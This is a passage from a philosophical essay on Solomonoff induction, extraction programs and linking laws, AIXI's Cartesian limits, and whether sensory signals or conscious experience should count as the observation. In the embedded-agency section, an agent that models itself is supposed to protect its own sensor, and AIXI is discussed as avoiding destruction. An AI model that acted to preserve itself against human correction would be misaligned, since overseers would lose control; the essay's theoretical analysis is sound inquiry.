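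The agreement between Hutter and the mailing list is some evidence that the two-part form is natural, since Hutter wanted predictive theories and the list wanted to know what has a mind. But the two were not fully independent, because Hutter presents his work as an extension of Schmidhuber's, and *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's short statement of the view, lists Schmidhuber among its sources.

### Locating an observer among quantum branches

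The estimates so far assume a single history. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at each quantum event into a branch for every possible outcome. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) treats this as a serious difficulty and credits it to Dai. The number of branches grows exponentially, so an address that includes the branch would be far longer than a stored copy of the observer. Many-worlds physics would then contribute essentially nothing to anyone's observations. Finney considers replacing it with single-history physics, but then the world program would have to list the outcome of every quantum event, unless a short program generates outcomes that only look random. He ends by considering a universe in which a small seed from before the big bang fixed everything, down to which sperm reached which egg.

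Finney counts more bits than the method requires. The extraction program doesn't need the address of an exact branch. It can use coin flips from its input tape to choose a branch with the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns, and then search that branch for an observer. All the runs of coin flips that lead to the same observation add to its weight, including those that differ only in events the observer never registers, such as the decay of an atom in a distant galaxy. An observation of n bits typically reflects at most about n bits of randomness. For Finney's observer-moment that is still gigabytes, but far fewer bits than there have been splittings since the big bang. The same reasoning applies to a single history with truly random events, so the program doesn't need the seed either.

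This reply reduces the advantage of using physics over simply storing the observation. Both methods must encode the random part of the record in full, so physics can save bits only on the rest.

### Code that does nothing in the world

To predict a robot's camera stream with Solomonoff's method, a program must simulate the robot's universe and also include code that reads off the part corresponding to the camera. The simulated physics runs the same way whether that code reads this robot's camera, a different one, or nothing. So the code has no effect on the simulated universe, although the prediction depends on it completely. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the future of AI, connected this to the philosophy of mind in 2012. He thought the code looked like epiphenomenal mind-stuff, meaning something that accompanies physical events but never influences them.

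He compared it to the "psychophysical laws" of the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers argues that a full physical description of the world would still leave open which experiences go with which physical states, and that extra laws are needed to connect them. The comparison fits only the general part of the extraction program, the linking law. Chalmers's laws would be the same for every subject, just as a rule for turning light on a chip into pixels is the same for every camera of that model. The rest of s picks out one camera or person and has no counterpart in a law of nature.

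Linking laws can make different predictions. Suppose engineers are about to rebuild the robot's camera from new materials that do the same job. One extraction program tracks the original lens and chip, and another tracks whatever is serving as the robot's camera. Both match all the footage so far, but their predictions for the next frame differ. Before that frame arrives, the shorter program has more weight, even if it predicts that the footage will stop. If the rebuilt camera then delivers a picture of the wall, the filter removes the program that tracked the old parts.

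One can accept all of this without accepting Chalmers's dualism. A camera has no experiences, as far as anyone knows, but its extraction program still needs a linking law, because a universal machine prints nothing about cameras unless its program specifies which bits to print. A physicalist can treat the linking law for a human being the same way.

### Does the shortest program really have two parts?

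Everything above assumes that the shortest programs for our observations consist of a world and a way of reading it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this into two assumptions. The first is that the machine, as it runs, simulates a world and then extracts an observer's observations from it. The second is that one stretch of the program's text codes for the world and a separate stretch codes for the extraction. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a program could do both jobs without having a separate passage for each.

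Hutter adopts the first assumption without arguing for it. He defines his hypotheses as pairs and lists the existence of an objective world among his premises, though he suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might count as evidence for an objective reality. Finney guesses that no other program as short as the two-part kind could produce anything as complex as an observer-moment. The Mandelbrot set, a fractal with a one-line formula, makes the guess plausible, because writing down the formula and some coordinates is much easier than storing every pixel of a detailed picture of one region. Carlsmith finds this fairly persuasive but points out that it compares only two options, simulating a world and storing the data bit by bit. The method covers all computable ways of producing a string, including many that no one has thought of, which make up the majority.

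Another argument is that a simplicity prior will settle on an external world because the simplest explanation of our experience is that we are observers in one. Carlsmith replies that he is more confident that the external world exists than that it is the simplest explanation. People don't have very firm intuitions about whether solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, is simpler than its denial, and those intuitions may not match the length of a program on some universal machine anyway.

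One can also argue from reliability instead of simplicity. We are in fact observers in an external world, and Solomonoff's method converges on the truth, so its best programs must contain such a world. Carlsmith worries that this begs the question, because someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to grant both premises. A more definite problem with the second premise is that Solomonoff's theorem covers only the predictions, not what the surviving programs compute to reach them. A program without a world in it would satisfy the theorem equally well if it printed the same bits.

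The assumption about the text has less support. A program might be shorter if it coded for the world and the extraction together. Carlsmith's example is an extraction program that treats the text of the world program as a coordinate and reads whatever lies at that point. This extraction program needs hardly any bits of its own, so locating an observer who happened to live there would take far fewer bits than locating anyone else.

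A standard theorem about complexity, the chain rule, answers part of this worry. Let x be a finite description of a world, x* its shortest program, and y the observation. Then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1)

Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y, and K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x* as input. So if a program builds a world in some identifiable part of its memory and extracts an observation from it, then however tangled its code, it is at most a constant shorter than the shortest program that specifies the world first and then the extraction.

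But the extraction program in the theorem can read the text of the world program, as in Carlsmith's example, so we can't work out the number of bits needed to specify a location by looking at the world alone. The constant also matters, because a hundred bits either way would rarely decide between two theories of physics but could easily outweigh the difference in the number of bits needed to locate two people in the same city.

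Carlsmith also raises a doubt about the content of the extraction program. A rule such as "print what the observer at this location observes" uses the concepts of an observer and an observation, and nobody knows how to write those in the language of physics, let alone briefly. A rule about quarks would be shorter, so it seems we should have expected to find ourselves with the record of some easily located quark. The filter partly answers this, since a program that prints a quark's history doesn't print what the person at the wall saw. But Carlsmith objects that the theory then looks worse for having led us to expect the quark's record. He concedes that rival theories about where we should expect to find ourselves also assume that we are observers.

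### What the extraction program must print

Suppose that both assumptions hold and that physicists have found q. The length of s for the person at the red wall still depends on what s has to print. If s has to print the impulses in the optic nerves, it must find two bundles of fibres and read their firing. Hutter suggests something similar, that the signals in the sensory nerves could take the place of the camera's data stream. If s has to print Finney's observer-moment, it must first read the activity of the brain and then use a model of the brain to remove whatever doesn't affect the experience. The rule for what to remove is part of the linking law, and nobody has written one yet.

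The extraction program s can be shorter when its output is longer. To print the entire state of the brain, s needs a rule for reading the physical state of the tissue, but no rule for deciding which parts of it the person is conscious of.

Finney wrote that the exact format of the specification would not be significant. That is true when a short program can convert one format into another, as when the same brain scan is stored in two kinds of file. It isn't true of the choice between nerve impulses and experience, because the impulses don't include the person's memories and no converter can supply them. A camera's observation is easy to identify because it is whatever comes down the camera's cable, but for a person we have to define what counts as the observation before we can count the bits in s.

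## Sensory signals as the observation

The simplest answer is to use the signals from an observer's senses as the observation. Hutter assumes that an observer's experience is a single binary sequence that gets longer with time. For a robot, this is the file in which it stores its camera's data. For a person, he suggests that it could be the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves. Everything the person learns has to arrive in this sequence, including school lessons, books and the results of experiments.

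Hutter calls this a "spartan" theory of knowledge. Traditional theories, such as the one that defines knowledge as justified true belief, start from beliefs and reasons, and therefore have to make assumptions about both. Hutter starts from bits and treats everything else as something the observer constructs from them. He says his only philosophical presupposition is that people can settle without controversy whether two finite strings are the same. (Later in the paper he also lists some bigger assumptions, such as that the world is computable.)

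The main merit of this position is that it gives the filter the yes or no it needs for every program, because two files either agree or differ at some first bit. People can find that bit even if they disagree about what red looks like.

Comparing a hypothesis's output with an observed string is uncontroversial only after someone has fixed the format of both. A camera's manufacturer decides how to turn light into bits, but nobody has done this for the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. The order in which we list the fibres matters little, because a short program can rearrange them. Timing precision matters more, because a record of impulses to the nearest millisecond can't be converted into one to the nearest tenth of a millisecond. The finer record can therefore rule out hypotheses that fit the coarser one.

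People also forget, while a camera's file stays complete. Hutter offers two ways to deal with this. One is to record a person's nerve signals from birth and let them look up any part, which would give them evidence that no actual person has. The other is to allow uncertain or partly remembered observations, but then people could disagree about whether a vague memory of a red wall matches a string, which is the kind of dispute that using bits was supposed to prevent.

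### Why the whole stream counts

If a person wants to predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow, the record should include everything they have sensed, such as the brightness of the sun on every previous day, the physics experiments they have done and the sight of their breakfast each morning. Machinelearning's *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction*, a wiki page, calls it a misconception that one can shorten the record to the part that seems relevant, for example by writing a 1 for each past sunrise.

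The two records can lead to different predictions. A program that prints 1s forever matches the short record and contains no sun. If astronomers found a stray star heading for the solar system, their announcement would be in the full stream and could change the prediction, but the string of 1s would stay the same.

Another of the wiki's examples is a program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and then takes an hour to print 5. If we record only the numbers, we leave out the pause, and the best hypothesis is a program that counts upwards. A person watching the screen would notice the pause, so the record should include it. If we write one blank for every second of waiting, the record has 3,600 blanks between the 4 and the 5, and the counting program fails to match it at the first blank.

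Anyone who shortens the sensory record must first decide what matters, which the method was supposed to determine. But at 1 megabit per second, the figure the Arbital character remembered for processed vision, thirty years of waking life come to about 600 trillion bits. Nobody can calculate with that much data, so in practice people still select some of it, as Hutter does when he compares two astronomical theories on the planetary tables alone.

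### Cai and the coloured tiles

Sensory signals don't come with a description of what caused them. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, discusses this using Cai, an imaginary agent that sees only patches of cyan, yellow and magenta. Suppose that Cai has seen sixteen patches so far, in four groups of four:

cyan yellow yellow magenta, cyan yellow yellow yellow, cyan yellow cyan magenta, cyan yellow yellow yellow

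Cai models its world as a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and its next shade depends only on its present shade and those of the tiles directly above, below, left and right of it. Cai is the middle tile. It interprets the four patches in each group as the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

The grid and the record use different colours, so Cai needs a linking law, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, to check one against the other. Under hypothesis A, cyan in the record means black in the grid, yellow means white and magenta means grey. Under hypothesis B, the pairing depends on direction. B agrees with A about the west and the north, but cyan means white to the south, and magenta means black to the east.

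| Direction | Colours seen | Tile under A | Tile under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | cyan every time | always black | always white |
| West | yellow every time | always white | always white |
| North | yellow, yellow, cyan, yellow | white, white, black, white | white, white, black, white |
| East | magenta, yellow, magenta, yellow | grey, white, grey, white | black, white, black, white |

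B has the more complex linking law. There are 6 ways to pair three colours with three shades, so stating A's pairing takes about 2.6 bits. There are 1,296 ways to choose a separate pairing for each of four directions, so stating B's pairings takes 10.3 bits. But B's world is simpler, because it needs only two shades. A plain table of a world's laws has one entry for every combination of a tile and its four neighbours. With three shades, the table has 243 entries and takes about 385 bits, while with two shades it has 32 entries and takes 32 bits.

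The following laws work for B. A black tile turns white if the tile below it or to its left is black. A white tile turns black if it has exactly one black neighbour and that neighbour is below it or to its left. Nothing else changes. If Cai's tile, the east tile and the north-east corner start black, and everything beyond the edge counts as white, the grid produces all sixteen colours. It then predicts cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta. If A's laws instead repeat the four groups in a cycle, which is possible with three shades, A predicts cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. The third patch will show which is wrong.

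So the choice of linking law can affect what Cai should expect to see. The prior must also penalise complex linking laws. Otherwise, any world could match any record without penalty, as with the crystal that matched a man's brain activity. But if only the most trivial linking laws were allowed, the prior would favour a world made of cyan and yellow patches. Sixteen colours are too few to support either hypothesis, because storing them takes only about 25 bits, less than B's table of laws. Cai would need a much longer record before a grid was worth including.

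*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a post from the same series, argues that Cai can't simply drop the linking law. Learning from experience needs one process that takes in data and another that holds expectations. Without data, Cai would never change its picture of the grid, and without expectations, it would see colours but learn nothing from them. If Cai had both but no rule to connect them, the colours it saw could never count for or against any belief about tiles.

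The post leaves open whether a single process could do both jobs, though its author can't say what that would look like. It mentions one possible exception, updateless decision theory, in which an agent doesn't revise its hypotheses at all. (Roughly, it decides in advance what to do for every input it might receive.)

The argument is convincing for an agent that models a world, but it doesn't show that every hypothesis needs a linking law. A program that prints the colours directly, without any tiles, already produces output in the record's format, so the filter can compare the two bit by bit. A linking law is therefore part of the complexity that including a world adds to a hypothesis.

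### Where to take the record

The person looking at the red wall wears glasses. Light passes through the glasses and the lens of the eye to the retina, which sends impulses along the optic nerve to the visual cortex. It is unclear which of these stages is the observation. Bensinger points out that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often fuzzy and can move.

If someone holds a magnifying glass in front of a robot's camera and the picture turns upside down, the simplest explanation is that the glass has flipped the image. The lens in the human eye also flips the image, but nobody can remove it as easily. It's hard to see why the magnifying glass should count as part of the world and the eye's lens as part of the observer.

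This hardly affects the length of a hypothesis. The world program simulates spectacles, eyes and nerves along with everything else, so the extraction program only needs to specify where to read the signal and in what format. But it can change which hypotheses match the observations.

Suppose the wall might be red paint or a large screen showing the same red. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor, and in bright light a suitable mixture from the screen can stimulate all three exactly as the paint does, even though the light is physically different. A record of the light in front of the spectacles would rule out one hypothesis, while a record of the optic nerve's signals would be consistent with both. The optic nerve is surely the better choice here, because a difference that the receptors can't register isn't evidence the person has.

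That suggests moving the record further in, but it isn't clear how far. An electrode on the visual cortex can make someone see a flash of light without any signal from the eyes. If the observation consists of impulses in the optic nerves, it doesn't include the flash, and no hypothesis has to explain it. Yet the flash may be the person's best clue that a surgeon is at work. A record taken in the visual cortex would include the flash. But the visual cortex also receives signals back from other parts of the brain, and these can carry expectations, so the record would depend partly on the beliefs it was supposed to test.

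The distinction in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* between information that causes updates and beliefs that get updated suggests a rule: take the record at the point where signals begin to change beliefs. In a robot with a separate unit for its hypotheses, that point could be a single cable. A brain processes signals in many stages and may have no such point. (It is a further question whether a person has access to raw nerve signals at all.)

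In ordinary science, it rarely matters exactly where along the sensory pathway the observation is recorded. Someone who prefers the Sun-centred model based on the light entering the eye will also prefer it based on the impulses leaving the eye. The location matters most in cases that philosophers use to raise doubts about the external world, such as dreams, electrodes and brains in vats. If a computer fed a brain exactly the impulses that its optic nerves would have carried from eyes looking at a wall, a record taken at the nerves couldn't show whether the impulses came from the computer or from seeing a wall.

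### Broken and rebuilt sensors

A rock is about to fall on a camera. What does the prior predict for the next frame?

Hutter's convention is to fill the rest of the sequence with zeros if an observer's lifetime is finite. If black is also coded as zeros, a smashed camera has the same record as one whose lens cap never comes off.

The universal prior can also represent a record that ends, because the shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. The probability that nothing follows x is

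1 − (M(x0) + M(x1)) / M(x)

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain the gap as allowing for an interaction that may stop at some finite time. A common step called normalisation removes the gap by dividing each prediction by the sum of all the predictions. A normalised prior gives no probability to the record ending, so the closest it can come to predicting the end of the camera's record is to predict darkness for ever.

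The probability that the footage ends when the rock lands depends on the linking law. One extraction program might calculate the light passing through a fixed point two metres above the ground, and it would keep printing the view from there after the rock had landed. Another might read the electric charges on the camera's chip, and its output would stop or go dark. If the camera is perfect and has never moved, both programs match all the footage so far, and the first may well be shorter because it doesn't have to locate a chip.

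Real cameras have dead pixels, and their pictures get noisier as the chip warms up. A program that only calculates light has to store each fault as a correction, whereas a program that reads the chip gets at least some of them from the simulated physics. So minor faults are evidence about what a major one would do. A robot whose picture has flickered whenever its battery ran low has some reason to expect that a rock hitting it would end the picture.

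When engineers rebuild a camera from equivalent parts, as in the earlier example, its past repairs also matter. If a technician once replaced the lens and the footage continued, the filter has already removed every program tied to the old lens. The body constantly replaces the molecules in its eyes and nerves, so a program that tracked a person's original atoms would have stopped matching their record long ago.

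The survivors can still disagree about a complete and sudden replacement. Some follow any device that takes over the job, while others follow gradual changes only. If nothing like this has happened before, the record can't separate them, and the prior has to decide by length. A distinction that is hard to state, such as the one between a repair and a replacement, costs bits, which counts against programs that use it. But "read whatever is connected to this cable" and "read this piece of silicon" both look short, and they give opposite answers. Without actual programs to compare, there is no general prediction. (If the engineers built two new cameras, the prior would also have to divide its probability between them.)

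If the footage continues, the filter removes the programs that predicted an end, so an observer whose record has continued through ten replacements should be fairly confident that it will continue through the eleventh. If the footage ends, no further bit arrives and the filter removes nothing, so no observer can learn from its own record that a replacement ended it.

### An agent outside its own world

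Bensinger makes a more general complaint about a model of agents that Hutter uses. In Hutter's best-known version, AIXI, an idealised agent predicts its inputs with a form of the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Bensinger pictures the arrangement as two Turing machines, Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent, and Everett is everything else that matters to her. Each has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape. They interact only by writing on their output tapes, and whatever one writes appears on the other's input tape.

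Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses, each with a probability of 25%: Everett always outputs 0, always outputs 1, copies her last bit, or reverses it. She outputs 1 and receives 1. This leaves "always 1" and "copies", at 50% each. If she likes receiving 1s, she can keep outputting 1 and never need to find out which is true.

Suppose that Everett can also erase Alice's work tape or smash her. None of her hypotheses covers this, because they are all about which bits will arrive on her input tape. In the real world, a pill can alter someone's memory and a volcano can destroy a robot without going through the senses first. Bensinger calls agents like Alice Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that interact. Bensinger thinks a Cartesian Cai might expect to keep seeing colours after an anvil crushed its tile.

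Bensinger's alternative is a Cai that occupies a three-by-three block of tiles in a nine-by-nine grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Its linking laws specify which of its own tiles correspond to its perceptions and decisions. This Cai could work out that it would stop seeing colours if its sensor were crushed and, if it had a goal, would try to protect the sensor. Bensinger describes the idea informally and says writing such a program is an open problem.

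Bensinger wants to keep the distinction between data and world. He uses a story written by a computer to show what happens when a program has too few distinctions between kinds of things. In 1976 a storytelling program called TALE-SPIN produced a story in which an ant fell into a river and gravity drowned. The program treated gravity as a character that had pulled the ant in, so gravity had to be in the river too, and unlike the ant, it had no friend to rescue it.

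Specialists in AIXI largely accept the diagnosis. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating them. There is also a mathematical reason AIXI can't consider environments that contain it. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI is too hard to compute to be part of one. For the same reason, if an AIXI agent's environment contains a second AIXI agent, the true description of that environment isn't among the first agent's hypotheses (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

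They disagree with Bensinger more about how much this matters. The essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that a small modification could probably fix or at least patch the problem. In the comments, its author adds that programs that stop printing can represent death, and that AIXI might consider them likely in some cases. The essay also notes that people survived for thousands of years while believing in souls separate from their bodies, and suggests that evolution dealt with the problem through pain. I find this comparison less reassuring than it sounds, because people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Much of our protection therefore seems to come from pain, which isn't part of the theory of prediction.

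The same essay gives a better reply, which involves tampering. Suppose AIXI can work out what it should have done in the past and can see what its robot body actually did. If the two sometimes differ because someone interfered with its computer, it can learn that events in the world affect whether its body obeys. Engineers could interfere harmlessly in this way before giving the agent any power. It might then avoid anvils for good reasons, even though it has no hypothesis in which it is the computer. Similarly, in the case of the flickering camera, small faults are evidence about large ones.

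Wyeth and Hutter also examine the most direct repair, which is to put the agent's actions into the same string as its perceptions and apply the universal prior to the whole string. If the world repeats every action back to the agent, the string looks like 00 11 00, where every second bit copies the one before, as in the earlier discussion of Bauwens and Kuznetsov. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the prior assigns to the correct copy does not converge to 1 without normalisation, but does with it.

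Together, these results imply that the missing probability is the probability that the record will end. The normalised prediction approaches certainty, so the probability of the wrong bit must shrink to zero. For these sequences, then, the prior repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the record being about to end, although it never does. The gap that allows the prior to represent death can also make it assign death a substantial probability for no good reason. But the result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent of this kind would ever choose such a sequence itself. Their positive result covers only deterministic worlds.

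Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that can use the same device. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself, though it still needs unlimited computing power. A more radical proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring makes the agent just some bits on the world's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

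Much of the charge doesn't depend on treating sensory signals as the observation. In Hutter's two-part hypotheses, the observer is inside the world, because the camera is part of u and the extraction program finds it there. The ideal reasoner who weighs the hypotheses can't be inside a computable world, but that would be equally true if the record consisted of experiences or brain states.

If the observation contains only sensory signals, the observer can learn about its own workings only from outside, for instance by looking at a brain scan. A computer's observation could also include internal readings, such as how much memory is in use, and the filter would treat those bits like any others. For a person, the equivalent would be to add thoughts and memories.

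## Conscious experience as the observation

Adding thoughts and memories to the sensory record would be one way to repair it. Leuenberger instead replaces the record with the subject's conscious experience. His argument has four premises:

1. The observation should leave out nothing that the subject may know.
2. It should contain no unwarranted assumptions about the outside world.
3. Sensory signals reach conscious decision-making only after heavy processing in the brain.
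4. Those signals don't include the subject's memories and thoughts.

These rule out both the short report "I see a red wall" and the nerve signals. A statement that there is a wall two metres away would assume something about the outside world. Leuenberger concludes that the observation is the entire experience and nothing more.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) gives another reason not to treat the signals from the sensory nerves as the observation. If someone's visual cortex is damaged while their eyes keep sending the same signals, their experience changes but the sensory record doesn't, so the record can't be a full account of the experience. Leuenberger switched to the nerve states of the whole brain in that paper, and only the later essay narrows the observation to what is conscious.

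In *Which is Fundamental?*, Finney (2005) arrives at experience by a different route, in reply to Lee Corbin, another member of his mailing list. Corbin had proposed that people are simply three-dimensional creatures in a world of atoms, and that nobody needs the hypothesis of observer-moments. Finney answered that observer-moments are "our raw experiences of the world", and that the world is the hypothesis that explains them. He still wanted to keep the world, and in his method worlds supply the weights, but only worlds that match the experience count. Many worlds match, because an observer contains far less information than a world.

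### Does an experience contain everything the subject knows?

Philosophers have long accepted something like the first premise. What a person may reasonably believe depends on their total evidence, because new evidence can cancel old evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), a man says his name is Fritz, which is a good reason to believe it until one learns that he is a pathological liar.

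The person at the wall might remember swallowing a hallucinogenic pill an hour ago. That memory is relevant to whether the wall is there, but the one second of optic nerve signals doesn't include it. This is a problem only for a short sensory record, because a record that runs from birth includes the sight and taste of the pill.

Thoughts are harder to recover from the senses. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 in their head gets 391 without any new signal from outside, and an ideal reasoner would learn nothing about the person's surroundings from the answer. But if the calculation takes a minute instead of the usual few seconds, the delay is evidence that something is wrong with the brain, and a program that had to match the experience would have to account for the delay.

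The experience also omits things the person knows. While looking at the wall, they aren't thinking of their mother's maiden name or what they ate for breakfast, although they could recall either at once if asked. By Leuenberger's own standard, the observation should include this knowledge too, which is an argument for including unconscious information.

The premise about processing brings back the worry about the visual cortex, that expectations in the record could come from the beliefs the record is supposed to test. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a hypothesis has to reproduce the experience whether or not the experience is accurate. If the brain fills in a patch of wall that the eyes never looked at, a program can simulate a wall without that patch, along with a brain that fills it in, and match the experience as well as a program that simulates the complete wall. The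 hypothesis then has to explain the expectations too.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people are frequently and grossly wrong about their own current experience, even when they reflect carefully, though they often assume they can't be. For example, when his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he searches his feelings, finds no anger and tells her so. He thinks he is usually mistaken, because she can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection.

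The eye picks up fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of vision, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Anyone can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from one side at arm's length. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before one can tell a jack from a queen. Yet most people looking at a desk say they experience a fairly large area, perhaps a square foot, sharply and all at once.

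Schwitzgebel grants that this measures what people can see, not what they experience, since the brain might fill in the rest. But he suspects they misjudge their experience too. When they wonder whether the stapler looks clear, they look at it, and then they do the same with the pen. Each object looks clear when they look at it, so they conclude that everything looked clear at once.

He concedes that a person looking at a bright red object in good light is unlikely to be wrong about having an experience of red. But some judgments about nearby objects are also easy, such as the judgment that one is sitting on a chair. And he sees no reason why a malevolent neurosurgeon couldn't produce the judgment "I'm experiencing red" while suppressing the red experience. He considers the common picture, in which we infer an outside world from secure knowledge of our own minds, "almost exactly backward".

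This counts against part of what Finney says. Finney adapts Descartes to "I think, therefore I am... an observer moment", which suggests that experience is what a person knows best. The experience can still be what a hypothesis must explain, even if the person describes it badly, as Schwarz would if he miscounted his pens.

But then the person can't apply the filter, because they don't know exactly what it should match. Leuenberger admits that nobody could write down the structure of their experience, if only because it contains too much information. He recommends working out what one would decide with such a description and then making that decision. This works when every experience the person might be having leads to the same decision. A desk that looks sharp all over and a desk that looks sharp only in one spot are both evidence that there is a desk. But the number of bits in the experience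 also matters, and it would differ greatly between the two.

There is also a tension in the first premise, because an experience can contain details that the subject overlooks or gets wrong. "May know" therefore has to cover whatever a perfect introspector could have noticed, and it's unclear why facts people miss in their own minds should count as their evidence when facts they miss in the room don't.

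### Known facts as evidence

The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the restriction of evidence to inner states. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he defends the view that a person's total evidence consists of all the truths they know, including truths about the outside world.

He derives this from how we use evidence. We use it to rule out hypotheses that contradict it, we look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and we condition on it when we calculate a probability. All of these uses require statements that can be true or false, and false ones would sometimes rule out true hypotheses. So evidence has to be true, and a person must know it to have it. He adds that if evidence consisted of inner states, a Holocaust denier who was consistent and blinkered enough might do well. But the relevant evidence is public, and most of it is historical fact.

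On this view, someone who sees the red wall in the normal way has the wall itself in their evidence, and can discard every program that doesn't contain one. Someone who dreams of the wall doesn't know there is a wall, so they have less evidence, even if the dream feels exactly the same.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. If a demon deceived a careful thinker by giving them exactly the experiences of an ordinary life, that thinker would seem just as reasonable as an undeceived one, which suggests that the two have the same evidence. Thomas Kelly supports this objection with an example in which a demon makes someone hallucinate blood on a knife. A young child in this situation might think "there's blood on the knife" without being able to think "it looks as if there's blood on the knife". The child then seems to know nothing that supports the belief, yet the belief is more reasonable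 than a whim.

Williamson accepts that the child may have no evidence. He replies that we approve of the child's general way of forming beliefs, which normally produces knowledge but was unlucky in this case. Another objection is that people can't always tell what they know. For example, someone who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra wrongly thinks their evidence includes having seen a zebra. Williamson answers that people can't always tell what they are experiencing either, and he finds his surroundings easier to assess than his inner life. Schwitzgebel's cases support him on this.

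So the claim that experience is more transparent than the world gives Leuenberger little help. How he uses the evidence gives him a better defence. If we include the wall in the evidence when asking what a simplicity prior implies about it, its probability is 1 before we have compared the lengths of any programs. Williamson can accept that, since he isn't trying to derive the wall from anything more basic. But then we can't use the prior to assess whether we are dreaming, whether a demon is deceiving us, or whether there is an external world. Restricting the observation to experience keeps those questions open. This is a reason to use experience as the evidence for those questions, but Williamson could still be right about evidence in history or astronomy.

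### Turning an experience into bits

A program can print only the experience structure, which Leuenberger calls Q.

Part of an experience, such as colour, might be encoded as a string of bits. If we give every pair among 100 shades a similarity score from 0 to 255, we get a table of 4,950 scores at 8 bits each, or 39,600 bits. The table depends on the order in which we list the shades, which has nothing to do with the experience. We can remove this dependence by trying every order and keeping the table that forms the smallest binary number. Two people with the same pattern of similarities then get the same string. A separate list can record which shade appears in each part of the visual field.

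This string represents the wall's colour by an entry that is closer to one neighbour than to another. It assigns that entry to every point on the wall, but nothing in the string is itself red.

Suppose Ana and Ben both call the wall red, but Ben experiences it the way Ana experiences grass, and experiences grass the way Ana experiences the wall. Suppose the swap also extends to every shade in between and preserves all the similarities between colours. Ana and Ben then have the same Q, so any program that prints Ana's also prints Ben's. Ana can't use the prior to work out which of the two kinds of colour experience she has.

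Human colours may not allow such a swap, because they aren't fully symmetrical. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so exchanging yellow and blue would alter the structure. But the problem would still arise for a simpler creature that had two colours with perfectly matching relations, and such a creature could exist.

Ana would probably say that she knows what red is like for her. If so, Q leaves out something she knows, and the first premise fails. The omission doesn't affect her predictions, because if the redness of red made a difference to anything she experienced later, that difference would be a relation between the earlier and later experiences, and Q includes such relations. Someone who only wants to know about the wall can therefore ignore the omission, but it is a serious gap if they want to know what it is like to be Ben.

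### Which structure is the experience?

Leuenberger mentions two proposals for encoding an experience. One comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi describes an abstract space whose dimensions are the elements of the system, and claims that the relations in this space are enough to specify the quality of an experience.

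In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) develop the idea into a geometry, using a space with one axis for every possible state of the system. Each part of the mechanism determines a point, and arrows between the points form a shape that "completely and univocally" characterises the experience. A system with 300 elements that can each be on or off has 2^300 states, so its space has more axes than the visible universe has atoms. No one could write out the shape in full, but its complexity can still be modest, because a short program could calculate it from a description of the mechanism and its current state.

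On this theory the shape fixes the experience completely, so two people with the same shape can't experience different colours. *Consciousness*, another paper on the theory, says that the shape determines why red feels different from blue. But that difference is a relation between two colours in one person, and relations aren't in dispute. Ana and Ben differ in something their relations don't determine, and anyone who thinks their case is possible will also think that two people with identical shapes could differ in the same way.

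The other proposal, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, uses hypersets, which, unlike ordinary sets, can contain themselves. This makes them suited to describing a mind that is aware of its own awareness. Many hypersets have a finite description despite the endless nesting, because one can draw them as a network with a loop.

Two experiences can match under one of these encodings but not another. Balduzzi and Tononi's shape depends on the mechanism as well as its state, so Ana and Ben could have the same table of similarities but different shapes if their brains were wired differently. Their experiences would then have the same string if it were based on similarities, but might not if it were based on shapes.

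This makes the proposal circular. We can't run the filter without knowing which structure an experience has, and that requires a theory of consciousness. We would normally choose a theory by checking how well it explains our observations, but we don't know what the observations are until we have chosen one. We also can't let each theory supply its own version of Q and then prefer the shortest total description, because that would select a theory on which experience is almost empty, since its program would have very little to print.

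Leuenberger sets the question aside and assumes that some mathematical structure is the right one. In the 2017 paper, he argues that the level of detail makes little difference, because the relative weights of minds made of the same material stay roughly constant across a wide range of resolutions. This helps when one description is a coarser version of another, but not when two theories disagree about what a person is experiencing. The sensory record has its own problems of format, but solving them doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

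### Is integrated experience computable?

The approach fails if no program can produce an experience. In *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) claim to prove that no computable process can integrate information the way conscious experience seems to.

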